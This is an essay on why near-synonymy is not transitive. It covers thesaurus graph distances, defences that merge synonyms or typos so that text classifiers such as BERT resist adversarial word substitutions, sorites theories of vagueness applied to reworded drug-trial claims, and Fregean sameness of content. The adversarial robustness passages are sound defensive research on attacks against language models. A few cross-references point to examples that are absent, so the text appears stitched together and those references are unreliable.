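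The thesaurus that Motter and colleagues studied in *Topology of the conceptual network of language* (2002) has over 30,000 entries, averaging more than 100 words each. According to *Complex networks and human language*, the shortest path between two words averages 3.16 steps, so about two intermediate words are usually enough to connect a random pair. Motter and colleagues explain that some words correspond to two or more very different concepts and act as shortcuts. The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reports that links through words with several meanings also shorten distances in WordNet.

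Eckler had also asked which two words in a dictionary are furthest apart. Wolfram's blog post *The Distance between "Zero" and "Hero"* answers this for a different source, the dictionary data in Mathematica. Its synonym graph has a main group of just under 20,000 words, and the next largest group has 37. The furthest pairs in the main group, including *dejectedness* and *expiate*, are 24 steps apart. This does not conflict with Motter's figure, which is an average rather than a maximum and comes from a thesaurus with a looser idea of synonymy.

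### One class for 19,122 words

The connected groups matter for text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Replacing a word with a near-synonym may change a classifier's output. One way to prevent this is to give all near-synonyms the same code before the text reaches the classifier. If *film* and *movie* both become code 17, replacing one with the other doesn't change the classifier's input.

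This method works for every replacement only if any two neighbouring words have the same code, which means that all the words in a chain, from *damp* to *soaked*, must share one code. The classes of the transitive closure are therefore the smallest classes for which no allowed replacement changes the classifier's input.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested this on a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary vectors often put opposites such as *good* and *bad* near each other because they appear in similar sentences, so Jia and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. Each word's neighbours were the nearest words within a set distance, up to a maximum of eight.

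In the transitive closure, 19,122 of the 50,000 words fell into one class, including *good*, *bad*, *excellent* and *terrible*. A classifier given only each word's class could not distinguish "The acting was excellent" from "The acting was terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so merging would have no effect on them. The remaining 6,489 words, about 13 per cent of the vocabulary, fell into smaller classes of two or more words.

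This result is more striking because the adjusted vectors keep *good* and *bad* apart as a pair. The closure still joins them if any series of neighbours connects the two words. Each word also has a single vector for all its senses, so the chains may include switches of sense as well as gradual drift. The figures do not show how much each contributed. Jia and colleagues concluded that merging would lose too much information and chose a different method for their classifiers.

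### Merging words that share a misspelling

A year later, three of the same researchers, Robin Jia, Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, returned to merging with a different kind of edit. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) aims to make classifiers withstand deliberate typos. In each word, an attacker may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two adjacent letters, but must leave the first and last letters alone. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, so testing a classifier on every version of a longer text is impractical.

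Jones and colleagues link two words if the same typo could come from either. For example, "aet" could be *at* with a letter added or *abet* with a letter deleted, so a reader who sees it cannot tell which word the writer meant. *Abet* and *about* are linked in the same way by "abot". *At* and *about* are not linked, because one edit to each cannot make them the same length. The three words therefore form a chain like *damp*, *moist* and *wet*.

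The first design gives one code to all the words in a connected group, which is the transitive closure again. Every typo of *at*, *abet* or *about* then receives the same code as all three words. Jones and colleagues call this stability. But the design loses what they call fidelity, since the classifier can no longer distinguish the common words *at* and *about*.

Their second design uses tighter clusters. It starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that most improve a combined score for stability and fidelity, stopping when no merger helps. The stability score depends on how many different codes a word's typos can receive, averaged over words and weighted by their frequency. This average is 1 if all of each word's typos receive the same code.

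The fidelity part penalises mergers that confuse common words. If two words make up fractions p and q of all text, the penalty for merging them is 2pq/(p + q). Suppose that *at* makes up 0.4 per cent of a text, *about* 0.2 per cent and *abet* 0.0001 per cent. The penalty is about 0.0027 for merging *at* with *about* and about 0.000002 for merging *at* with *abet*, so it makes sense to put *abet* with *at* and leave *about* on its own. A typo that could come from two words receives the code of the more common one, so only the typos of *abet* can end up with more than one code, and *abet* hardly ever occurs.

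Jones and colleagues built clusters from 100,000 common words and tested them with Google's language model BERT on six tasks, including judging film reviews and comparing sentences. The table gives averages over the six tasks. The last column shows the share of test examples for which every possible set of typos leads to the same code.

| System | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Accuracy with the worst typos (%) | Examples with only one code (%) |
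|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | at most 6.6 | |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2 | at most 35.3 | |
| BERT with connected groups | 72.7 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| BERT with tighter clusters | 76.1 | 71.3 | 45.9 |

The figures for the first two systems are upper bounds because the search for harmful typos was limited, and a longer search could find more. For the encoded systems, the researchers checked every possible code except in a tiny share of examples with more than 10,000 codes, which they counted as failures, so these figures are exact apart from those examples.

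The tighter clusters are less stable than the connected groups but give better results on both measures. Jones and colleagues also varied the weight given to fidelity on film reviews. As the weight increased, accuracy on clean text kept rising, worst-case accuracy rose and then fell, and the gap between the two kept growing. A classifier needs enough distinct codes to get the clean text right before it can benefit from giving the same answer to every misspelling.

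Jones and colleagues also tried an attack that scrambles all the letters of a word except the first and last, so that *perturbation* can become "peabreuottin". Under this attack, two words are related exactly when they have the same first letter, last letter and collection of letters in between. This is a case of F(x) = F(y), so the relation is already transitive and the closure adds nothing. With one code for each class, BERT had an accuracy of 81.4 per cent on both clean and scrambled text, 4.8 points below its normal accuracy on clean text. The loss was 13.5 points with the connected groups for ordinary typos. Without the codes, BERT's accuracy on scrambled text fell to 15.7 per cent.

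According to Jones and colleagues, the method extends easily to synonyms. The graph is easy to build, but Jia's test had already shown that its connected groups would be useless for judging film reviews. Tighter clusters would avoid putting *good* and *bad* in the same class, but they would give some pairs of near-synonyms different codes. With misspellings, the clusters can often be chosen so that this problem affects only rare words such as *abet*, but many of the words between *good* and *bad* are common.

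### One code for each cluster of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, merged synonyms without taking the full transitive closure. They too used word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, and they counted up to ten of a word's nearest neighbors within a distance of 0.5 as its synonyms. Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and skips any word that already has a code. It handles each remaining word as follows.

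1. If any of the word's synonyms has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. If none has, the word becomes its own code.
2. The word's code then passes to all its synonyms that still lack one.

No word changes its code, so a boundary forms wherever two codes meet. The boundaries depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the words. In the chain *damp*, *moist*, *wet*, *soaked*, if the algorithm starts with *wet*, that word becomes its own code, and the algorithm assigns the same code to *moist* and *soaked*. *Damp* then gets the code through *moist*, so all four words end up in one class, just as in the transitive closure.

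Now suppose it starts with *damp* and then moves to *soaked*. *Moist* gets the same code as *damp*. The only synonym of *soaked*, *wet*, has no code yet, so *soaked* becomes its own code and *wet* gets that code too. The classes are {*damp*, *moist*} and {*soaked*, *wet*}, and replacing *moist* with *wet* changes what the classifier receives.

Wang and colleagues found that the order in which they went through the vocabulary had little effect on accuracy on ordinary text but a large effect under attack. Random order gave poor protection, and protection improved rapidly as they put more of the common words first. They attribute this to frequency order giving each cluster the code of its most common word.

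They tested the method against three programs that search for harmful replacements. On IMDB film reviews, BERT was 92.3 per cent accurate with normal training and 89.5 per cent accurate with the codes. The three attacks reduced the normally trained model's accuracy to between 24.5 and 40.7 per cent, but the encoded model stayed at 89.3 per cent under all of them. A sentiment classifier could hardly be this accurate if *good* and *bad* had the same code, so the boundaries seem to have kept most opposites apart. On Yahoo! Answers questions, which the model had to sort into ten topics, the codes reduced accuracy from 77.7 to 76.2 per cent on ordinary text and raised it from at most 34.3 to at least 66.4 per cent under attack.

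These results are for particular attacks, on 200 texts sampled for each model and dataset. They do not certify robustness, since neighbouring words can have different codes and a better search might exploit that. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, could check every code a misspelled sentence might receive.

The distance limit of 0.5 is a compromise between protection and lost information. As Wang and colleagues raised it from zero, accuracy under attack rose quickly, peaked at 0.5 and then fell. They attribute the fall to semantic drift, because a larger limit admits words that are not close synonyms. Accuracy on ordinary text declined only slightly throughout. The number of synonyms per word had a similar optimum at ten for the older kinds of neural network, but it made little difference to BERT.

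To test whether merging would erase fine distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced a random tenth of the words in news articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4 per cent, and they concluded that losing such distinctions was not a significant concern. But that classifier had only to sort articles into world news, sports, business and science or technology. A story about a football match is still recognisable as sport after a tenth of its words are replaced. It would also be recognisable if *narrow* and *crushing* had the same code, though the reader would no longer know what kind of win it was. In the tests with misspellings, the loss depended heavily on the task. With the tighter clusters, BERT lost 3.9 points at judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing, and 15.5 points at judging whether one sentence follows from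 another, contradicts it or does neither.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists synonym encoding among the defences that identify or control the attacker's changes. Wang and colleagues also mention a related method, base-inflection encoding, which reduces inflected words to their base forms, so *walks* and *walked* both become *walk*. This avoids most chains because sharing a base form is another case of F(x) = F(y), though a few forms, such as *saw*, belong to two words.

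Jones and colleagues suggest encodings that take account of context. Such an encoding could give *light* one code in "a light suitcase" and another in "a light blue", much as WordNet puts the two senses in separate sets. This would remove many of the shortcuts, but the encoding would be harder to keep stable because the attacker can also change the surrounding words. It also would not help with *clever*, *cunning*, *sly* and *furtive*, which can all describe the same dealer in the same sentence.

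## A chain of rewordings and the theories of vagueness

A drug company could reword the result of a trial in seven small steps.

1. The drug cured almost all patients.
2. The drug cured the great majority of patients.
3. The drug cured most patients.
4. The drug cured a large share of patients.
5. The drug cured many patients.
6. The drug cured a good number of patients.
7. The drug cured several patients.
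8. The drug cured some patients.

An editor who saw only two neighbouring versions might well accept one in place of the other. But the first sentence suggests that something like 190 of 200 patients recovered, and the company could publish the last even if only six did. Checking each version against the trial data wouldn't stop the chain, because if 190 patients did recover, all eight sentences are true, though the later ones are misleading.

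Editors use "means the same" loosely, so "means the same as sentence 1" is a vague predicate, and the chain yields a sorites argument.

- Sentence 1 means the same as sentence 1.
- If sentence 1 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 2.
- If sentence 2 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 3.
- If sentence 3 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 4.
- If sentence 4 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 5.
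- If sentence 5 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 6.
- If sentence 6 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 7.
- If sentence 7 means the same as sentence 1, so does sentence 8.
- Therefore sentence 8 means the same as sentence 1.

Near-synonymy is not transitive, so the "if" premises cannot all be true. But we still don't know which of them fails, or why each looked acceptable. Someone might say that the step from 2 to 3 fails, since a drug that cures 51 per cent of patients cures most of them but not the great majority. We could then add versions in between, such as "cured about 90 per cent" and "cured about 89 per cent", until no single step seems to fail.

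### Wright's tolerance argument

Crispin Wright, who named the tolerance principle, gave a reason for accepting every "if" premise. In *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975), he does not assume that vague words are tolerant. A word might lack a sharp boundary only because nobody has settled where it goes, as when two neighbouring countries have agreed to have a frontier but not where to put it. Because there is to be a frontier, it is false that a single pace towards the other country always leaves a traveller in the country he started from. If *heap* were like this, its meaning would allow someone to draw the missing line.

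Wright's answer uses what he calls the governing view. On this view, speaking a language means following rules, as playing chess does, and competent speakers can discover these rules by reflecting on how they justify using a word, how they teach it, what they can perceive and remember, and what they use the classification for. He argues that such reflection shows vague words to be tolerant.

*Heap* is a word for rough judgements, so it would be absurd to have to count grains to obey the order "Pour out a heap of sand here". People learn *red* from samples and apply it from memory, so a change of shade too slight to remember cannot make the word stop applying. Whether someone counts as a *child* affects their rights and duties, and it would be unfair to change these because of a difference of one heartbeat.

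The words in the rewordings are vague in the way *heap* is. Wright remarks that if stress diseases are more widespread in "highly concentrated" populations, this would probably stop being true if the phrase were given an exact numerical definition. "Almost all" and "many" are similarly useful because people can apply them without counting. An editor likewise decides whether sentence 4 means the same as sentence 1 by reading them. If ordinary reading settles the question, a difference that ordinary readers ignore should not change the answer.

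Wright concluded that tolerant words are incoherent, because their rules lead step by step to calling a pinch of salt a heap. But people use *heap* consistently enough to inform one another, so they cannot simply be following those rules. Wright therefore rejected the governing view. He compared speakers to public-spirited citizens who keep a tax system working by not exploiting its loopholes. In *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox*, Wright (1987) later attributed the plausibility of the paradox's premises to the governing view.

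Wright also notes that teaching a word with a sample amounts to the instruction "apply it to things like this", which does not cover something that resembles one of those things but not the sample itself. In "means the same as sentence 1", the sample is sentence 1. Anyone who compares sentence 8 with sentence 1 can see that they differ, but the middle of the chain is harder to judge. If sentence 3 passes when the editor compares it with sentence 1, and sentence 4 is hardly different from sentence 3, failing sentence 4 seems arbitrary.

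### A line nobody can find

The epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defends in his 1994 book *Vagueness*, keeps classical logic and holds that exactly one of the "if" premises is false. On this theory, vague words have sharp boundaries, and vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. If sentence 3 is the last that means the same as sentence 1, the premise from 3 to 4 is false and the other six are true.

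Williamson also explains why nobody could find the line. Rough judgement needs a margin for error, so an editor can know that a sentence means the same as the first only if the sentences very close to it do too. If the line falls after sentence 3, she can know that sentence 2 passes. If she accepts sentence 3, she is right only by luck, because she would probably have judged sentence 4 the same way. On his account, the "if" premises look true because they resemble a weaker principle that is true, that if an editor *knows* one sentence passes, the next one passes.

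Critics ask what could put the boundary between sentences 3 and 4, since words get their meaning from how people use them and nothing in readers' use of "means the same" seems to single out that step. Williamson replies that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of use in a way that nobody can calculate, and that other theories offer no way to calculate meaning from use either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats falsity as the absence of truth, so if readers are as ready to deny as to affirm that sentence 4 means the same as sentence 1, the claim is false.

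That answer depends on which claim comes first. If the editor had started with the claim that sentence 4 *differs* in meaning from sentence 1, the same reasoning would make that claim false, and sentence 4 would pass.

### Every way of sharpening the phrase

In supervaluationism, a vague word has no hidden boundary. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates vagueness with an invented word for numbers, *nice₁*. A number is nice₁ if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13. Nothing settles whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice₁, so there is no further fact to discover. We could sharpen the word by drawing a line somewhere in the gap. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

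Suppose the acceptable sharpenings of "means the same as sentence 1" draw the line after sentence 2, sentence 3 or sentence 4. Sentence 2 means the same as sentence 1 on all three sharpenings and sentence 5 on none, while sentences 3 and 4 are unsettled. The premise from 2 to 3 fails if the line comes after sentence 2 but holds on the other two sharpenings, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the premises from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The argument is valid, but only its other four premises are true.

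Every sharpening has a last sentence that passes, so it is true that the chain has one. But "this is the last sentence that passes" is not true of sentence 2, 3 or 4, and it is false of all the others. This is odd because, if one of eight sentences has a property, we normally expect "this sentence has the property" to be true of a particular one.

Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular sentence that can truly be called the last, and there is none. Similarly, before a raffle is drawn, one of the tickets will win, although nothing yet makes any particular ticket the winner. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe grants that the result is counterintuitive but accepts it because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

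### Small losses that add up

Degree theories let a sentence mean the same as the first sentence in the chain to any degree between 0 and 1. In *Almost Identical with Itself*, Saario (2020) sets out several logics for such degrees. In Łukasiewicz logic, "if A then B" has the value 1 when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 minus the drop in truth from A to B.

Suppose the degree falls by 0.14 at each step of the chain. The eight sentences have the degrees 1, 0.86, 0.72, 0.58, 0.44, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.02. Every "if" premise has the value 0.86, which explains why each one seems nearly right.

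The logic's rule for joining statements adds up the amounts by which they fall short of 1, so A and B together have the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The first premise has the value 1, and joining the "if" premises to it one at a time gives 0.86, 0.72 and so on down to 0.02. Although each premise is true or close to true, together they are almost wholly false. The conclusion has the same value as the joined premises, so it is no less true than they are together.

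Whether the argument is valid depends on what degree of truth counts as good enough. If only a value of 1 is good enough, the argument is valid, but not all its premises are good enough. If 0.8 is good enough, all the premises are, but the argument is invalid, because it goes from sentence 2 and the next "if" premise, both at 0.86, to a verdict on sentence 3 with a value of only 0.72.

It is unclear what could make 0.58 rather than 0.6 the right number for sentence 4. Numbers also put all rewordings in a single order. "The drug cured most patients" changes the quantity in the first sentence, and "The drug helped almost all patients" changes the benefit. There may be no answer to which is closer to the original.

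Dominic Hyde treats the numbers as a formal device that doesn't measure real degrees of truth. Nicholas Smith allows a vague word many acceptable interpretations and calls a statement simply true only if it is true on all of them. We could then say that sentence 2 is closer to sentence 1 than sentence 8 is, because that holds for every reasonable set of numbers. We could leave the other comparison open.

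### A boundary that moves with the comparison

In her 1994 reply, Diana Raffman considers a person who judges the items of a series in order. For example, an editor might accept sentences 2, 3 and 4 and then decide at sentence 5 that the meaning has changed. According to Raffman, the editor's standard shifts at that moment, so the editor would now also reject sentence 4, and perhaps sentence 3, despite having just accepted them. The editor therefore never draws the line between the two sentences being compared.

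Each "if" premise seems true because it is easy to confuse with a true claim about two sentences considered as a pair. The sorites argument works only if the verdict on sentence 4 stays the same when we compare it first with sentence 3 and then with sentence 5, but the verdict may change between comparisons.

Critics object that this describes how people think as they work through a series, whereas the paradox seems to be about the items themselves. In *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment* (2011), the logician Robert van Rooij objects to such theories in general. He argues that if the context keeps shifting up to the last pair, the contradiction comes back, and if it stops shifting earlier, there is a sharp cutoff between two similar things after all.

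Raffman's later theory, from 2014, has an answer to the second half of this dilemma because it gives a vague word several permissible stopping places even within one context. Editors could stop after sentence 2, 3 or 4, and each choice would be arbitrary but correct. Whichever they choose, one "if" premise is false. An editor who continues past somebody else's stopping place makes no mistake, so a stopping place is not a boundary in the troubling sense.

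### Tolerance without chaining

To keep the tolerance principle, van Rooij gives up the assumption that if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A.

His account starts with a similarity relation that need not be transitive, like the coffee drinker's indifference. The notation x ~ y means that x and y are similar. Suppose each of the eight sentences is similar only to itself and its immediate neighbours, and an editor who is forced to draw a line counts only sentences 1, 2 and 3 as meaning the same as sentence 1. Let S(x) be the claim that x means the same as sentence 1. This claim can be true in three ways.

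- S(x) is classically true if x is in the set.
- S(x) is tolerantly true if at least one sentence similar to x is in the set.
- S(x) is strictly true if every sentence similar to x is in the set.

*Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Égré, van Rooij et al., 2012) motivates tolerant truth with an example. A man named John first divides people into tall and not tall as sharply as he can. He then judges them one at a time and may adjust his line. At this stage he may call someone tall who was just below the line, because that person looks like someone above it.

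"Not A" is tolerantly true if A is not strictly true, and strictly true if A is not tolerantly true. The table applies these rules to the chain.

| Sentence | S strictly true | S classically true | S tolerantly true | "Not S" tolerantly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 to 8 | no | no | no | yes |

Sentences 3 and 4 are the borderline cases. Tolerantly speaking, each of them both does and does not mean the same as sentence 1.

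The tolerance principle, that if S(x) and x ~ y then S(y), is tolerantly true wherever the editor draws the line. An "if" statement is tolerantly true unless its first half is strictly true and its second half is not tolerantly true. This cannot happen here because, if S(x) is strictly true, everything similar to x is in the set, including y. S(y) is then classically true and therefore tolerantly true.

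Van Rooij then says that a conclusion follows from some premises if it is tolerantly true whenever they are classically true. The standard for premises is higher than for conclusions, and this prevents chaining. Given 1 ~ 2, S(2) follows from S(1), because if sentence 1 is in the set, sentence 2 is similar to something in the set. S(3) follows from S(2) in the same way. But S(3) does not follow from S(1) alone, because the editor might have put only sentence 1 in the set, and then sentence 3 is similar to nothing in it.

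If the line falls after sentence 3, the breakdown comes later. S(3) is classically true, so the inference to S(4) makes S(4) tolerantly true. The inference from S(4) to S(5) is also valid, but its premise is only tolerantly true, so the inference guarantees nothing about S(5), which is not even tolerantly true.

The "if" premises do not avoid this problem. All seven are tolerantly true, but they would have to be classically true to support a conclusion. The premise from 3 to 4 is not classically true, because sentence 3 is in the set and sentence 4 is outside it.

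Cobreros and colleagues compare all nine ways of pairing a standard for premises with a standard for conclusions. They prefer strict premises and tolerant conclusions, which allow two steps instead of one. If S(1) is strictly true, sentence 2 is in the set, so S(3) is tolerantly true, but S(4) need not be. Only this pairing both makes the tolerance principle valid and makes a conclusion follow from some premises exactly when the corresponding "if" statement is valid. It also keeps the rule that P and "if P then Q" give Q.

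The philosopher Michael Dummett held that chaining inferences is essential to proof. Cobreros and colleagues answer with a proof procedure that covers all nine pairings. The strict-to-tolerant pairing also gives the same results as classical logic for arguments that mention neither similarity nor identity, so chaining is safe in those arguments. The logic therefore has proofs, but people who reason about similarity still cannot always use a proved conclusion as a new premise.

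The account also makes it tolerantly true that sentence 4 means the same as sentence 1 and sentence 3 does not, although sentence 3 is closer to sentence 1. Van Rooij's explanation is that saying so would mislead, because hearers interpret a remark in the strongest sense that could make it true and would conclude that sentence 4 is the closer of the two. Another limitation is that Cobreros and colleagues treat similarity as all-or-nothing, though it may be just as unclear whether "most" is similar enough to "a large share of".

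### Deciding whether a rewording still counts

Suppose the editor of a medical newsletter must decide which of these versions can replace sentence 1. With the lines and numbers assumed above, she can accept sentence 2 and reject sentence 8 under all five theories, but what she should do with the versions in between depends on the theory.

If Williamson is right, there is a correct answer about sentence 4, and two editors who disagree about it cannot both be right. Since nobody can find the point where the meaning changes, a careful editor accepts only versions that clearly keep it, so she will sometimes reject a version that does mean the same.

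On Fine's theory, she can accept whatever passes on every reasonable sharpening and reject whatever fails on every one. Sentences 3 and 4 pass on some sharpenings and fail on others, so there is nothing to find out about them. The newsletter can adopt a house rule either way, as long as it doesn't present the rule as a discovery about what the words already meant.

If truth comes in degrees, the editor should keep a running total of the losses. Suppose she allows a loss of at most 0.3 from the original. Sentence 3 passes with a loss of 0.28 and sentence 4 fails with 0.42, though neither is more than 0.14 from the version before it. She still has to choose the limit and find a way to measure the losses.

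In Raffman's theories, the order of reading matters. An editor who starts at sentence 8 and works back may stop in a different place from one who starts at sentence 1, and neither is necessarily mistaken. If the newsletter wants its editors to agree, it has to have them all make the same comparison, for example by reading each version next to the original.

Van Rooij's logic requires a record of how each version was approved. The editor may accept sentence 4 because it resembles sentence 3, which passed in its own right, but she may not accept sentence 5 because it resembles sentence 4. If each approved version replaces the newsletter's master copy, she can no longer tell whether the current sentence passed in its own right or only by resemblance to an earlier one.

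## The dead parrot series and sentences that say the same thing

Each of the drug company's rewordings weakens the claim a little, so the last sentence can be true when the first is false. In other chains, every sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances, yet readers may accept that each rewording keeps the meaning without accepting that the last sentence means the same as the first. To describe such cases, Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, call two sentences cognitive synonyms for a person if they play the same role in that person's thinking. The person would draw the same conclusions from supposing either sentence and would change the same beliefs on learning either.

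Cognitive synonymy depends on what a person knows. "Groundhogs are rodents" and "Woodchucks are rodents" are cognitive synonyms for most zoologists, who know that both names refer to the same animal, but not for somebody who has never heard of woodchucks.

Berto and Hornischer take their main example from a Monty Python sketch in which a customer tries to return a dead parrot to a pet shop. The shopkeeper won't admit that the bird is dead, so the customer tells him that it has passed on, is no more, has ceased to be, and so on, ending with "This is an ex-parrot!" A competent speaker would treat each line as equivalent to the next, but might hesitate to call the first and last equivalent. A dead parrot series is any run of sentences in which neighbours are cognitive synonyms but the ends are not. Berto and Hornischer admit that they chose the sketch because it is funny and that it may not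 persuade anyone. Most people who know the idioms can tell that all the lines report the same death.

### Five equations

In *Granularity problems*, Bjerring and Schwarz give a stronger example, a series of algebraic equations in which each step is trivial but the whole is not. The following is a short series of this kind, where x and y are numbers.

1. xy = x + y
2. xy − x − y = 0
3. xy − x − y + 1 = 1
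4. x(y − 1) − (y − 1) = 1
5. (x − 1)(y − 1) = 1

The first step subtracts x and y from both sides, and the second adds 1 to both sides. The third rewrites the left side in terms of y − 1, and the fourth factors out y − 1. Every step works backwards too, so for any two numbers the equations are either all true or all false. For example, they are all true of 3 and 1.5, whose product and sum are both 4.5.

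Someone who remembers school algebra can check each of these steps at a glance, but few people would immediately see that equations 1 and 5 are equivalent. The two equations are also useful for different things. If x and y are whole numbers, equation 5 quickly shows that they are both 2 or both 0, because two whole numbers have a product of 1 only if both are 1 or both are −1. Getting the same answer from equation 1 takes more work.

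In the sentences about the manager, small differences in meaning added up. Here the sentences are all true in the same circumstances, but the effort of seeing that they are equivalent adds up.

### Frege's test

The German logician Gottlob Frege wanted a test for when two sentences express the same thought. According to Bentzen's *Sense, reference, and computation* (2020), he told the philosopher Edmund Husserl in a 1906 letter that logical analysis is impossible without one. The test usually associated with him, now called equipollence, is that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts either as true must immediately accept the other. "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" and "The evening star is a body illuminated by the sun" fail the test because someone who doesn't know that both names refer to Venus could accept one and reject the other.

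The test is about what a person can see by comparing two sentences directly, so it need not be transitive. Frege's requirement is plausible only for people who are considering both sentences. People who accept equation 1 and then look at equation 2 have to accept it at once, but they can reasonably wonder whether equation 5 is true, because they may never have thought of the three equations in between. The test would be transitive if it were only about who accepts what, since if everyone who accepts A accepts B, and everyone who accepts B accepts C, then everyone who accepts A accepts C.

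Bentzen notes that we have no rigorous account of what it means to accept something "immediately". Bjerring and Schwarz point out that what counts as immediate depends on the person. An algebra student may wonder whether x = ln y and y = eˣ can differ in truth value, while her teacher finds it obvious that they cannot. For an ideal thinker who sees every consequence at once, all five equations are equipollent and the relation may well be transitive. It is also transitive for somebody so confused that each sentence is equipollent only to itself. Transitivity fails for people between these extremes, including everybody who does algebra.

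Despite this problem, Schellenberg's *Sameness of Fregean sense* (2012) defends a version of equipollence after rejecting two other tests, one of them logical equivalence. Berto and Hornischer raise a different objection, that equipollence ignores what sentences are about. Hardly any competent speaker could rationally accept "2 is a number" and reject "Triangles have three angles", or the reverse, yet only the second is about triangles.

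### One content for each sentence

Bjerring and Schwarz argue that equipollence cannot be the test for having the same content. If each sentence has one content, then two sentences have the same content when their contents are identical, and identity is transitive while equipollence is not. The argument applies whether contents are sets of circumstances, structured objects, states of mind or something else. Barcelo suggests that people who want a non-transitive synonymy should therefore define it as something other than sameness of content, for example as each sentence obviously entailing the other.

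A theory that gives each sentence one content has to sort the five equations into classes by content, as the shopkeeper did with the cups. If the only boundary is between equations 4 and 5, then 1 and 4 have the same content but 4 and 5 do not, even though the equivalence of 4 and 5 is much easier to see. The theory can avoid such arbitrary divisions only by putting all five equations in one class or giving each its own.

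Some philosophers take the content of a sentence to be the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. The five equations then have the same content, but so do "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many primes", since both are true in every possible world. Others hold that no two sentences ever share a content. If they are right, "I nearly fell" and "I almost fell" say different things, and Euclid's discovery that there are infinitely many primes was not the discovery that the number of primes is infinite.

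Other theories use a rule to decide which sentences have the same content, but the rule can give odd results. On one view, sentences differ in content if they differ in grammatical structure or in what their words refer to. "3 < 9" and "9 > 3" then have different contents. But "Hesperus is Phosphorus" has the same content as "Hesperus is Hesperus", because both names refer to Venus, even though only the first was a discovery.

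Bjerring and Schwarz argue that the problem remains even if the divisions are vague, as the boundaries in the drug company's chain may be. We can choose a series in which neighbours clearly have the same content and the ends clearly don't, and *clearly* having the same content is also transitive. Anyone who still thinks that contents are vague has to say that some step is not a clear case. That is plausible for the step from "most patients" to "a large share of patients", but less so for the equations, because we can split any doubtful step into smaller ones.

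The problem also arises in translation, where it takes only three sentences. Woodchucks are also called whistle-pigs, so somebody who knows only one of the names could believe that there are woodchucks without believing that there are whistle-pigs. Where that difference matters, "There are woodchucks" and "There are whistle-pigs" should have different contents. But Bjerring and Schwarz say that German has only one word for the animal, so both sentences translate as "Es gibt Waldmurmeltiere". If each had the same content as its translation, the two English sentences would have the same content.

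Bjerring and Schwarz see two ways forward. Philosophers could stop assigning contents and study relations such as synonymy directly, and then it wouldn't matter if these relations were not transitive. Or they could keep contents that are too coarse or too fine and explain away the judgments that conflict with them. For example, the sentence "Euclid believed that there are infinitely many primes" may do more than relate Euclid to the content of the words after "that". If so, "2 + 2 = 4" could have the same content as "there are infinitely many primes", and we wouldn't have to say that whoever believes one believes the other.

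Philosophers still disagree about how finely to divide contents. Jago argues in *A Granular Synthesis* that a division between sets of possible worlds and the finest distinctions is worth taking seriously. *Saying the Same Thing* (2026) responds to Timothy Williamson, who thinks that contents are sets of possible worlds and that people judge otherwise because they rely on faulty rules of thumb. It replies that anyone can produce as many pairs of sentences as they like that are true in the same worlds but say different things.

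### Three arguments for transitivity

Even without assuming that sentences have contents, there are reasons to think that cognitive synonymy is transitive. Berto and Hornischer give three arguments.

The first returns to the definition of synonyms as expressions that can be swapped without changing any truth value, but counts only swaps in certain allowed contexts. A context is a sentence with a gap, such as "Paul has no wedding ring because …". Filling this gap with "he is a bachelor" or "he is an unmarried man" gives sentences with the same truth value. Synonymy stays transitive under this definition, whichever contexts we allow.

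The definition must restrict which contexts count. If it allows "Jane's exact words were …", no two different sentences are synonyms. If it allows too few contexts, it counts expressions as synonyms when they merely happen to apply to the same things. The philosopher W. V. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". They are interchangeable in simple descriptions of actual animals, but not after "necessarily", because a creature could have a heart without having a kidney.

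In the second argument, two sentences are cognitive synonyms if the same conclusions are easy to draw from both. This relation is transitive even if "easy to draw from" is not, because if A and B have the same easy conclusions, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. If x and y are whole numbers, the conclusion that they are both 2 or both 0 is easy to draw from equation 5 but not from equation 1. It must therefore become easy somewhere in the run, and the equations just before and after that point are not synonyms by this definition, however trivial the step between them looks.

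One reply to both arguments is that the relevant contexts or conclusions depend on which pair we are comparing. For neighbouring equations, it might matter only whether they have the same solutions, while for equations 1 and 5 it might also matter how easy the solutions are to find. Each neighbouring pair would then pass a weaker test than the one the two ends fail. A shift of standards like the one Raffman describes would be one reason the tests differ. But this reply needs an independent way to decide which contexts are relevant to each pair. Otherwise anyone could make two sentences synonyms by leaving out whatever distinguishes them.

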